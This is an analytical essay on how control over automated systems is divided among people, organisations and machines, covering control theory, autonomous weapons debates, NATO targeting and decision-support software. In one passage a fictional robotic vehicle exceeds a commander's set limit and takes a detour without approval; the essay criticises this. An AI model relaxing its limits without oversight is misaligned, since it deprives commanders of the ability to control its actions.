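# Distributed human control over complex automated systems

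## What it takes to control an automated system

Distributed human control is an arrangement in which several people, organisations and technical components each determine part of what an automated system does, and none of them controls all of it. Aircraft, ships, air strikes, partly self-driving cars and AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) all work this way to some degree. A pilot flies an airliner, but the programmers of the flight computer, the airline that trained the pilot and the agency that certified the aircraft have already determined some of what it will do. Human control here means that people can make the system do what they intend and prevent it from doing what they don't. Engineers and accident researchers have studied the problem for decades, and since 2013 campaigners and diplomats have also argued about it because of weapons that select their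 own targets.

### A person heating a room

Suppose someone wants a cold room at 20 degrees and has a radiator with a valve. She reads the thermometer, opens the valve, waits, reads again and closes it a little. Commands go out, information about their effect (feedback) comes back, and the next command depends on it. Engineers call this circuit a control loop. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), lists what any controller must have, human or automatic:

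- a goal, here 20 degrees;
- a way of affecting the system, here the valve;
- a model of the system, meaning some grasp of how it responds to commands;
- a way of finding out its present state, here the thermometer.

A thermostat has all four. Its model amounts to a variable or two, whereas air traffic control needs a great many.

People easily forget that a controller needs a model of the system. A radiator takes a while to warm up, and someone who does not know this will open the valve, feel no change, open it further and end up with a room that is far too hot. Leveson distinguishes delays in the device that carries out the command, in the process and in the readings. Together, these delays limit how fast and how far a controller can correct a disturbance, so a means of acting is useful only if it works in time.

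An accident at a chemical plant in England that Leveson retells illustrates how control can be lost while every part works. A computer regulated the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm after any fault. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a trickle, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The software lacked a rule that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does, and only the system's designers could have supplied it, well before the accident.

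The same four conditions apply to organisations. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management mainly in nuclear power, use control theory's terms for them: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function. People in organisations also need authority, meaning recognised permission to decide. A caretaker may be able to reach the boiler but not be allowed to touch it, while the manager who has permission is in another town. Leveson describes a whole industry as a stack of control loops. Legislatures constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and so on down to the operator and the machine, while reports and accidents carry information back up. The upper loops are slow, since a technical standard can take years to change, which is one reason higher levels delegate decisions to lower ones.

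### Why one controller runs out of responses

A controller can meet all these conditions and still be limited in how well it can control the outcome. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby derived this limit from a game. One player, representing the disturbances, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and the regulator wants it to vary as little as possible.

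Suppose that no column contains the same letter twice. The regulator can then hold the outcome steady only by moving to a fresh column for each new row. With nine rows and three columns, the fresh columns run out after the third row, and a second letter has to come in at the fourth. A third comes in at the seventh. Three different outcomes are the best the regulator can do, and a less favourable table will give more. In general, r rows and c columns leave at least r/c outcomes. If "variety" is the logarithm of the number of distinct states, this becomes:

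variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances requiring different ones.

Suppose the woman with the radiator now has two rooms, and one valve controls the heat in both. Each room may be a step too cold, right, or a step too warm, which makes nine combinations. She has three moves, because she can open the valve a step, leave it, or close it a step. If both rooms are cold, opening the valve corrects both. If one is cold and the other warm, no move will correct both. She can get both rooms right in three of the nine cases. A separate valve on each radiator gives her nine moves and full control again.

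With ten rooms there are 59,049 combinations. Ten valves give the operator enough possible responses in principle, but she does not have time to attend to every room. If she needs a minute to read and reset each room, and a room drifts out of range five minutes after she leaves it, she can look after only about five rooms, however skilled she is. Ashby made the same point about economists and ecologists who try to control systems far larger than themselves. A regulator's fixed capacity can be used on some disturbances rather than others, but rearranging its internal parts will not increase the total it can handle.

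Ashby named several ways around the limit. One is to lower the standard. Another is to enlarge the regulator, which in the house means hiring a second person or fitting thermostats. A third is to discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. If all the rooms on the north side cool together when the wind turns, for example, one valve will serve them all. Passive protection, such as a tortoise's shell or insulation in a wall, also helps. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, describes a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment with two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

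These exceptions affect how far the law can be relied on. It is a theorem about tables, so no invention will overturn it. But it can't be used to work out how many controllers an airline or an army needs, because nobody can list all the distinct disturbances either one faces. It does explain why large systems divide control. When the variety of disturbances exceeds what one person can answer, and nobody can reduce it or tolerate worse results, other people or machines have to provide some of the responses.

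### Supervising a machine that does the work

With a thermostat in each of the ten rooms, the woman's job becomes setting the temperatures, checking on the rooms from time to time and stepping in when a thermostat sticks. This is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A fuller list of the supervisor's tasks is planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosis, intervention and learning from experience.

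The supervisor still needs a model of the rooms and now also needs a model of the thermostats, so the job is no lighter than before. Leveson gives the example of the American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot wanted to fly towards the radio beacon Rozo, which was marked R on his chart, so he typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The pilot had a goal and a working means of acting on it, but his model of the automation was wrong.

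Good automation can also make the first model harder to keep up to date. Ashby observed that a good regulator stops disturbances from reaching whatever it protects, so someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn has no idea what the weather is like outside. Similarly, a supervisor who watches only the regulated temperature may not learn of a storm until the machine can no longer cope with it.

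Writers on military automation classify these arrangements by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a human command before each action. The British government described its Reaper drones this way in 2012, telling parliament that any use of their weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, reproduces the statement. A person is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) includes in this class the automatic modes of missile defences, which many countries use so that simultaneous attacks do not overwhelm a ship or base. A person is "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene once the machine has started.

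All three labels assume one operator facing one machine, and they describe how close that operator is to the final step. That closeness is a poor measure of control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes sensor-fused shells, which search an area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The commander can do nothing more after launch, so he counts as out of the loop. Yet he chose the area shortly beforehand and knows its size, the shell searches only for a short time, and engineers fixed in advance what counts as a match. These conditions limit what the shell can hit, though imperfectly, since the engine of a tractor or a school bus may also match. By contrast, a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but controls almost nothing.

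### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The example of a person at the button also comes from Article 36, and it did a lot to shape the later debate. In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war. Article 36 replied in April that both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little, since someone always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate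 information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Article 36 based its case for such control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantive control. Critics complained that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 agreed but replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what the control consists of. This is a fair reply, but it concedes that the phrase alone does not specify what control is required.

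The elements that Article 36 proposed look much like those of the control loop. Predictable and transparent technology makes an accurate model possible. The user needs to know the outcome sought, which corresponds to the goal, and the context of use, which corresponds to the state of the system. Timely judgement and the chance to intervene are the means of acting. Accountability has no counterpart in the control loop. Article 36 also held that, in equally complex surroundings, operating independently over a larger area and for a longer time always reduces control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change.

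On one point, the group stands between the single-operator and distributed views. It accepted that the necessary information may come from a wide system of people and machines, but insisted that this knowledge must at some point come together in one informed human judgement about each attack. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether that is necessary, or whether control can be adequate while spread across many people. States have not settled the question. In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they discuss the matter, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia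 would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.

### Who, what and when

Some of the confusion comes from using "control" for several different things. Control is a practical ability. Oversight is a form of control that involves watching with the power to intervene, so an inspector who reads the temperature log but cannot act on it does not oversee the heating. Authority is permission. A burglar who adjusts the boiler has control without authority, which stays with the owner of the house even while they are away on holiday. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome, and it may fall on someone who had little control, oversight or authority.

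The Cali crash shows how easily that happens. Leveson gives seven plausible explanations for why the pilot's keystroke led to disaster. Two concern the crew, and the others concern the mismatch between chart and computer, the design of the computer's display, the airline's training, what the suppliers told the airlines, and the lack of a common international standard. Investigators who want someone to blame can stop at the first explanation. In Leveson's review of aerospace accidents involving software, most of the reports went no further than assigning blame, usually to the operators.

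A distributed view starts by asking who controls what, and when. Even a simple weapon involves several things to control. Article 36 (2014) noted that people expect human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects, and different people may control each of these. At the English reactor, the engineers who wrote the fault rule controlled what the computer would do in any emergency, before anyone had switched it on. Any control the operators had over the cooling water was limited to the short time between the alarm and the lifting of the relief valve.

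## How people divide control: the example of an air strike

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog by Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, questions the common assumption that the pilot of a crewed aircraft controls what it bombs. Her example is a routine mission on an overcast night in heavy rain. An F-16 attacks a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to coordinates set in advance. The pilot flies the aircraft and presses the switch that releases the bombs. By then other people have chosen the compound, judged the attack lawful and picked the weapon, and the pilot will probably never see what the bombs hit.

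### Before the briefing

These people follow a procedure called the targeting cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's version. First, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states' representatives sit, decides to intervene, sets the campaign's goals and approves broad classes of target, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander then takes over. The cycle itself has six phases: setting military objectives, developing targets, matching weapons or other means to them, assigning the missions to units, planning and carrying them out, and assessing the results. The phases overlap, and the results of one attack can change the objectives of the next.

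Staff do most of the important work on the compound while developing it as a target. Intelligence analysts work out what the compound does for the enemy and what an attack on it would achieve. Analysing a whole target system, such as an air defence network, can take months. The staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the compound has the function they believe it has. Next they validate it by assessing whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would be lawful, and whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive. They also consider what might happen to civilians nearby and what would happen if nobody attacked. Several commands review the file before it reaches a board of legal, political and military advisers and national representatives. The commander hears from the board, then approves, rejects or suspends the target.

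Other specialists calculate which weapons would have the desired effect, and how many are needed. They also estimate the harm to civilians and the damage to their property. The commander needs that estimate to judge proportionality, the legal test of whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The unit that receives the mission repeats similar steps in more detail. According to *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), the unit's planners may consider factors such as the time and direction of the attack, how the bomb's fragments will spread and how civilians usually move about the area.

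Someone who looks for human control only when a weapon goes off will miss all of this. Ekelhof points out that staff may develop and approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use on it.

### From the briefing to the blast

The F-16 pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, the recommended weapons, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. The estimate is low, provided that the crew takes the precautions planners have already worked out. The flight then follows a sequence that air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

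| Phase | What the pilot knows and does | What other people or machines contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Studies the target package | Intelligence staff have described the compound, specialists have recommended the bombs, and the commander has approved the attack |
| Find | Flies towards the zone from which the bombs can reach the compound | Planners have supplied the coordinates |
| Fix | Cannot see the compound, and relies on the instruments and the earlier checks | Intelligence staff have identified the compound as a military target |
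| Track | Keeps flying towards the release zone, since a building does not move | The coordinates stay the same |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact, before or after take-off | Legal advisers and the commander have considered the law and the risk to civilians |
| Engage | Presses the release switch inside the zone | A computer indicates the best moment, and the bomb then steers itself by satellite |
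| Assess | Reports what little is visible, often only whether the bomb hit | Other staff may have to gather more evidence of the damage |

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or carry out a legal analysis. Tactical command directs the flight, but when the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low, it commonly lets the pilot strike without requesting approval in the air. The pilot therefore has to trust the superiors who checked the target, the computer that indicates when to release the bomb, and the guidance system that steers the bomb to the coordinates.

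The pilot has most of what any controller needs: a goal, a means of acting and a fair idea of how the aircraft and the bomb behave. But the pilot has no independent way of finding out the present state of the compound. The pilot still has a real power to refuse to press the switch, but cloud hides most of the things that would give a reason to refuse, such as a bus parked at the gate.

Ekelhof leaves open whether this amounts to meaningful human control. One can argue that a pilot who presses a switch when a computer indicates the moment is just the kind of person at the "fire" button that Article 36 dismissed. One can also argue that the pilot makes an informed decision if the briefing was good enough, because the pilot anticipates the effect of a known weapon on a known target. The second reading seems fairer, since the pilot knows far more than someone who responds to a light, although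 the pilot's knowledge of the compound is only as current as the intelligence behind the briefing.

### When there is no time to plan

The attack on the compound is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target early enough to schedule an attack on it. In dynamic targeting, the target appears unexpectedly, or staff knew it was somewhere in the area but had not found or selected it in time to schedule an attack. In Roorda's example, targeting is deliberate if planners have approved an attack on a particular enemy vehicle at a particular place, and dynamic if they have approved attacks only on enemy vehicles of a certain type, which someone still has to find and check.

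A pilot on a dynamic mission may take off knowing little more than which area to patrol and when. Details of a target arrive by radio during the flight, and the sender keeps them short so that the pilot can act quickly. Ekelhof says that the pilot's part in keeping the attack lawful can be very different in these conditions, but she also describes pilots who strike without knowing what kind of target they are attacking or why. So when planners decide less in advance, the pilot does not necessarily decide more, and may know even less than the pilot above the clouds did.

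Staff still have to identify the target, consider the law and estimate the harm to civilians, but in much less time. Roorda adds that someone with the authority to approve the engagement must still do so, which distinguishes dynamic targeting from a unit's immediate response when an enemy attacks it. The division of work among the planners, the tactical command and the cockpit therefore changes between missions, even if the aircraft, the bomb and the switch are the same.

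### Control by an organisation

Ekelhof concludes that control over an air strike is distributed. Many individuals, and sometimes technologies, exercise parts of it at different stages of the targeting cycle, and there is often no single ultimate decision. She therefore thinks people should ask how the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions, including those it makes long before anyone arms a bomb, and not only whether the operator has meaningful control over the weapon. She developed this argument in her article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) and her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019).

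Research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American organisation, on US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan gives some support for this. Its analysts, whom Ekelhof cites in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, and that focusing only on the aircraft had increased the risk to civilians.

Her critics could reply that hardly anyone ever held the narrow view she attacks. An early contributor to the debate, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, maintains that meaningful human control never required physical control of a weapon, and that it includes the procedures and doctrines through which people manage a war. The remaining disagreement is about Article 36's demand that one person bring the knowledge together when judging each attack. In the F-16 case the best candidate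 is the commander, who hears the lawyers, sees the estimate of civilian harm and approves the target and means. But the commander decides well before the bombs fall, and the pilot who drops them knows less. So one person may bring the knowledge together, but hours or days too early to include the latest changes at the compound.

Ekelhof's evidence is unusually close to the practice she describes. She interviewed or talked with more than fifty practitioners, including pilots and other operators, intelligence officers, planners, commanders and legal advisers. She also attended targeting courses and observed exercises and war games. Little had been published about what aircrew do on such missions, so her account of the cockpit rests mainly on interviews. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the text of *Lifting the Fog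 of Targeting* for release. The interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check what they said. Her work mostly covers planned attacks by NATO and other Western forces.

The F-16 mission is an illustration of what typically happens, so readers cannot compare it with the record of an actual strike. It is good evidence that forces divide control in this way, but it does not show how often the vetting fails, or how often a pilot bombs a place that has changed since the staff last looked at it.

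### If the scene changes

The main objection centers on that last possibility. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, even if the weapon then selects its targets without further human help. This idea is known in the debate as the "wider loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), find it too permissive, and they count Ekelhof and Roorda among its sources. They accept that it has some application to planned attacks on known objects, but see little use for it with targets that nobody knew about during planning. Where civilians are present, they argue, it leaves a state with a duty to take care of them but no ability to do so, because none of its agents can influence what happens after launch. The ICRC told diplomats in 2019 that the "wider loop" did not adequately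 capture the human control that the laws of war require.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) illustrates the danger with the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering weapon that circles over an area looking for something to attack. It can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without an operator stepping in, and civilians may come into sight at any time in those hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve three purposes: prevent a weapon's failures from harming civilians, make sure that someone is accountable, and keep decisions about life and death with a moral agent. Planners can plausibly achieve the last two, but once the weapon is out of reach, they can prevent a failure from harming civilians only if they foresaw it.

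Roorda had already given the best reply, which is that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can influence its direct effects. A sniper passes it when pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that can take new instructions in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes when the machine sets off, before it has found any. A person decides whether to pass that point, and has to consider how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect. If that is too uncertain, the person must postpone the attack, cancel it or change the plan. Planners can shorten the time, shrink the area, name more specific targets, choose targets that look nothing like civilian objects, warn people to leave or put a cordon around the place.

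These measures remove disturbances, so that a controller with few responses can still cope. They make planning a real form of control. The objection goes too far if it implies that control requires someone to watch until the end, since nobody can call back an ordinary bullet either. But Roorda's reply also depends on planners being able to predict events for as long as the weapon operates. They might be able to do this for a few minutes at an isolated compound, or for several hours over open sea. They could not do it for nine hours over a town, so a conscientious commander who followed Roorda's test would have to refuse to use the weapon there.

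In the F-16 strike, the time the bomb takes to fall matters less than the time since the last reliable observation of the compound, which may have been made days before take-off. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* mentions a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may have begun to return to the building. Tactical command could radio the pilot to turn back at any point before the bomb is released, but only if somebody has noticed the change and can tell tactical command in time. An organisation that relies on distributed control therefore has to assign someone to watch for such changes.

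Amoroso and Tamburrini would let an autonomous weapon carry out a planned attack if a human operator confirmed that no change in circumstances had made the attack unlawful. The pilot in the cloud could not meet even this modest condition without help from someone who could see the compound. If the condition applied to crewed aircraft, it would rule out some missions of a kind that Ekelhof calls routine.

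One could conclude from the F-16 case that the condition is unrealistic or that the routine is not careful enough, but one case cannot settle which. It does undermine a common assumption in the diplomatic talks that operators of today's weapons already have the control that autonomous weapons would take away. Ekelhof worries that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. That is a reason to understand how air forces work before writing the rules, but their current practice is not necessarily acceptable.

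Ekelhof acknowledges that mistakes happen in such a complex process. She quotes a US Air Force warning that staff absorbed in daily detail can slip into "blind target servicing", unguided by strategy. NATO members learned from their campaigns in the Balkans, in Libya and against Islamic State that a force can easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. It then mostly reacts to events, without the months of analysis that justify trust in the planners. Ekelhof also warns that software used to sort intelligence can influence which targets reach the list.

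### From control to command

In a more recent paper, *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing the word "control" because control conflicts with autonomy, in both machines and human subordinates. They take the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt but base it instead on mission command, an approach with Prussian roots that most Western armies profess to follow. Under mission command, a commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Meaningful human command would extend this to machines. The UN talks have meanwhile kept the word "control" in a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

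In their fictional example, a robotic vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks the middle one and puts concealment ahead of speed. The commander also orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, but this adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when it is already under way and approves it.

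Replacing "control" with "command" has some advantages. It draws attention to the person who sets the purpose and the limits, whom people tend to overlook when they debate the role of operators. It also still applies when an enemy jams the radio link, whereas a rule that someone must always be able to intervene is useless then. And it matches how armed forces already assign responsibility. In the F-16 case, "command" describes the joint force commander's role well, and few people would say that this commander controlled the bomb.

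But command is mainly a matter of authority. Under the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. A commander can do all of this and still be unable to affect what a machine does next. In the story of the vehicle, the machine relaxed a limit just when nobody could check its reasoning, and the outcome was good because the writers chose it. If a weapon had relaxed a limit on where it could strike in the same way, the commander's later approval would have done little for anyone in its path.

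Hepworth and colleagues would still set limits. They want engineers to certify what a machine can do and its decisions to remain visible to the commander. However, they would place accountability with the military unit as a whole, which might make it harder to identify who could have prevented a particular harm. Some of the contrast between "command" and "control" also comes from their definition of meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* describes a broader current usage that includes how engineers design and develop a weapon. In that usage, "control" already covers much of what "command" is meant to add.

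Mission command also depends on a commander being able to leave much unsaid, because a lieutenant has had the same training, knows the same law and will recognise when an order no longer makes sense. Machines lack this shared background and judgement. Hepworth and colleagues agree that trust between commander and machine cannot be mutual, and would replace it with confidence in the machine's performance within set bounds. They rate machines as suited to most of the other principles of mission command, but they support this largely with the vehicle story, which is not a test of a real machine. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only in people, mostly with questionnaires, and have not yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a commander's intent.

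## How software that selects and recommends shares in control

Much of the software in a military headquarters gathers information, ranks it or recommends actions, and a person then decides. Although that person still approves each attack, this kind of software, called a decision support system, can influence the outcome in at least five ways. Its designers and the staff who supply its data determine which data it uses. It flags some objects and passes over others. It ranks the ones it has flagged. It may offer one answer as the default, which a person must act to change. The faster it supplies cases, the less time the person has for each.

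*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an online feature by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, combines these influences in a fictional story. An army's software intercepts a text message and translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The software then rates the phone owner's likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, and it classes anyone who scores seven or more as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the result. If the designers had set the threshold at eight, the software would not have classed the man as a member. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, so it illustrates how these influences could combine but is not evidence of how often they do.

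Software can prompt an attack just by flagging a possible target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander made the decision to attack, but on Shabibi's account he would probably not have known about the vehicle without the software.

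### Describing, predicting and recommending

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) distinguishes three uses of decision support. Descriptive support collects and organises data, for example by mapping every truck that cameras recorded at a warehouse this week. Predictive support looks for patterns in past data and estimates probabilities, such as an 80 per cent chance that the warehouse holds ammunition. Prescriptive support recommends a course of action, such as bombing the warehouse tonight.

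In practice, these functions overlap. A map that colours likely ammunition stores red contains a prediction, and a list in order of probability is in effect advice about where to start. The Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American company Palantir, does some of all three. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

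A recommendation can also leave out an entire question. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike could comply with the law and a policy adviser consider whether it should happen. A lawful strike may still anger a third party whose support a peace settlement needs. A list of targets ranked by military value doesn't include that risk unless someone has added it, and staff who work through the list quickly may not consider it.

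### Ten thousand objects and forty approvals

Suppose an air force watches a district with 10,000 buildings and vehicles. A hundred of them are military, although nobody knows that number. Software gives every object a score and passes the 50 highest to an analyst. She reads a file on each one, approves 40 and rejects 10. In these invented figures, the result is:

| | In the district | On the list | Approved | Rejected | Left off the list |
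|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 100 | 38 | 36 | 2 | 62 |
| Civilian | 9,900 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 9,888 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 9,950 |

The analyst rejected eight of the twelve civilian objects on the list, perhaps because a photograph showed children in a yard. She also rejected two military objects. With more time she might have corrected some of her six mistakes.

She may be a careful reviewer, as her rejection of one target in five suggests, but she decided about only 50 of the 10,000 objects. The software settled the rest, including 62 military objects that it left off and that she could not have found because she had no files on them.

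Leaving something off a list of targets can cause harm, even though nobody will bomb it. One of the 62 omitted may be a rocket launcher that fires on a town the next day. Another may be a fuel store in open country, and destroying it might have stopped the same enemy trucks as bombing a depot between blocks of flats. The analyst who approves the depot cannot compare it with the fuel store, because she has never seen that option.

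She also cannot catch some errors on the list itself. Suppose one of the four civilian buildings got its high score because an old record calls it a barracks, and the file she reads comes from the same record. The file will then agree with the score, and she will not find the mistake however long she studies it. She needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the street.

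Other people could check what the software discards, but this is slow. A tester who examined 200 of the 9,950 objects at random would expect to find about one military object, and more than a quarter of the time would find none. To expect ten, the tester would have to examine about 1,600. Designers can do this before anyone uses the software, but an analyst with a deadline can't.

The deadline and the default change the result again, even if the analyst's skill and the software's scores stay the same. With 150 minutes, she can spend three minutes on each file, but with 25 minutes she has only 30 seconds for each. Suppose time runs out after 35 files. The other 15 objects become targets without anyone having read about them if approval is the default, and drop out if rejection is the default.

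No analyst can study 10,000 objects. Without the software, a group of officers would have narrowed them down, and the analyst would not have seen what they discarded either. The software might well miss fewer relevant objects than the officers would. But she could ask the officers why they had dropped a building, and one officer's mistake would affect only the files that officer handled, whereas a faulty scoring rule affects the whole district. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, raises a similar worry about targeting software. He argues that a design flaw can easily have outsized effects because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

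### When the reviewer defers to the machine

The example assumes that the analyst judges every file on its merits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make her miss more civilian objects. If she caught only four of the twelve when a high score appeared beside each file, she would send eight on to be attacked instead of four. Automation bias can also make people overlook whatever the machine has not flagged. In the district, that would mean treating the 9,950 discarded objects as cleared, when the software had only ranked them lower.

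Bode describes automation bias as one of the best-documented biases in this field. She cites a 2010 article by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey to show that the bias grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reviews research on how it develops. Operators are more likely to trust a system the longer it has performed well, even against their own experienced judgement. Those who seldom have to act also lose skill and become less sensitive to signs of trouble. Their organisation may then conclude that people intervene too slowly, and automate more.

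The American Patriot air defence system is one of their examples. It has fired on friendly aircraft and reacted to targets that did not exist. An army investigation found that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. This is good evidence that supervision can fail in a real military force, but weaker evidence about an analyst reading a ranked list, who has a different task and usually more than a few seconds to decide.

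Neither Bode nor Tsamados and colleagues give a figure for how often targeting staff wrongly defer to software. Researchers could measure this by having analysts judge comparable files with and without the machine's score, and planting errors in some of them. The approval rate alone would not be enough, because an analyst who approves 49 objects out of 50 has been careless if twelve of the 50 are civilian, but has made no mistakes if the only civilian object is the one rejected.

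### Agent, tool or teammate

Bode concludes from these problems that people should ask about human agency, by which she means the capacity to make choices and act, and not only about control. She argues that when an analyst works with software, agency develops from their interaction rather than belonging to each in a fixed amount, so she calls it distributed agency. Each practice, meaning a routine way of working with a machine, falls on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency.

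In the invented district, an analyst who picks a building herself and has the software fetch its records would be near the human end. Working from the list of 50, with plenty of time and access to other sources, would be nearer the middle. Working from the same list with 30 seconds per file and approval as the default would be close to the machine end. Bode wants armed forces to map their practices this way, track how they shift over time and decide which ones they can accept. A position near the machine end may matter little for processing data but a great deal for nominating targets.

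The spectrum is useful for comparing two versions of the same routine, but it has no units, so two officers could place the same practice at different points. It also combines factors that can change independently. For example, an analyst with a good summary of all 10,000 objects knows more about the district than she could have learned alone, but has less say in what she looks at.

Part of Bode's evidence that practices drift towards the machine comes from *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), which uses public information on air defences, loitering munitions and decision support. She finds that people still authorise attacks with all three, but that the complexity and speed of the work reduce the quality of their control. Operators of air defences may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then only a couple of seconds to decide. Her analysis of air defences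 draws on five disasters, in which forces shot down three airliners and twice fired on their own side. These cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they can show how control fails but not how often it does.

The rival view treats software as a tool and attributes whatever it does to the people who made it, supplied its data and relied on it. Bode finds this view in much American and British military thinking. Its great advantage is that it keeps responsibility with people. A court can question a programmer or a commander, and either might want to blame the software's "agency". Bode partly agrees with this view. She rejects the idea that machines have agency separate from people, because people design the software and label the data it learns from.

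Supporters of the tool view are wrong when they assume that human and machine strengths simply add up. In the example, the number of civilian objects that got through depended on the deadline and the default as well as on the analyst's skill and the software's accuracy. Supporters can reply that every tool changes what its user does, and that a competent maker allows for this. This is a good reply, and it means that one can accept Bode's observations about overload and time pressure without believing that software has any agency.

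The choice of view still affects how people explain an accident. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Bode counts it among the failures caused partly by the difficulty of working with a complex air defence system. Both explanations can be true but, as with the Cali crash, blaming only the crew would leave the system unchanged.

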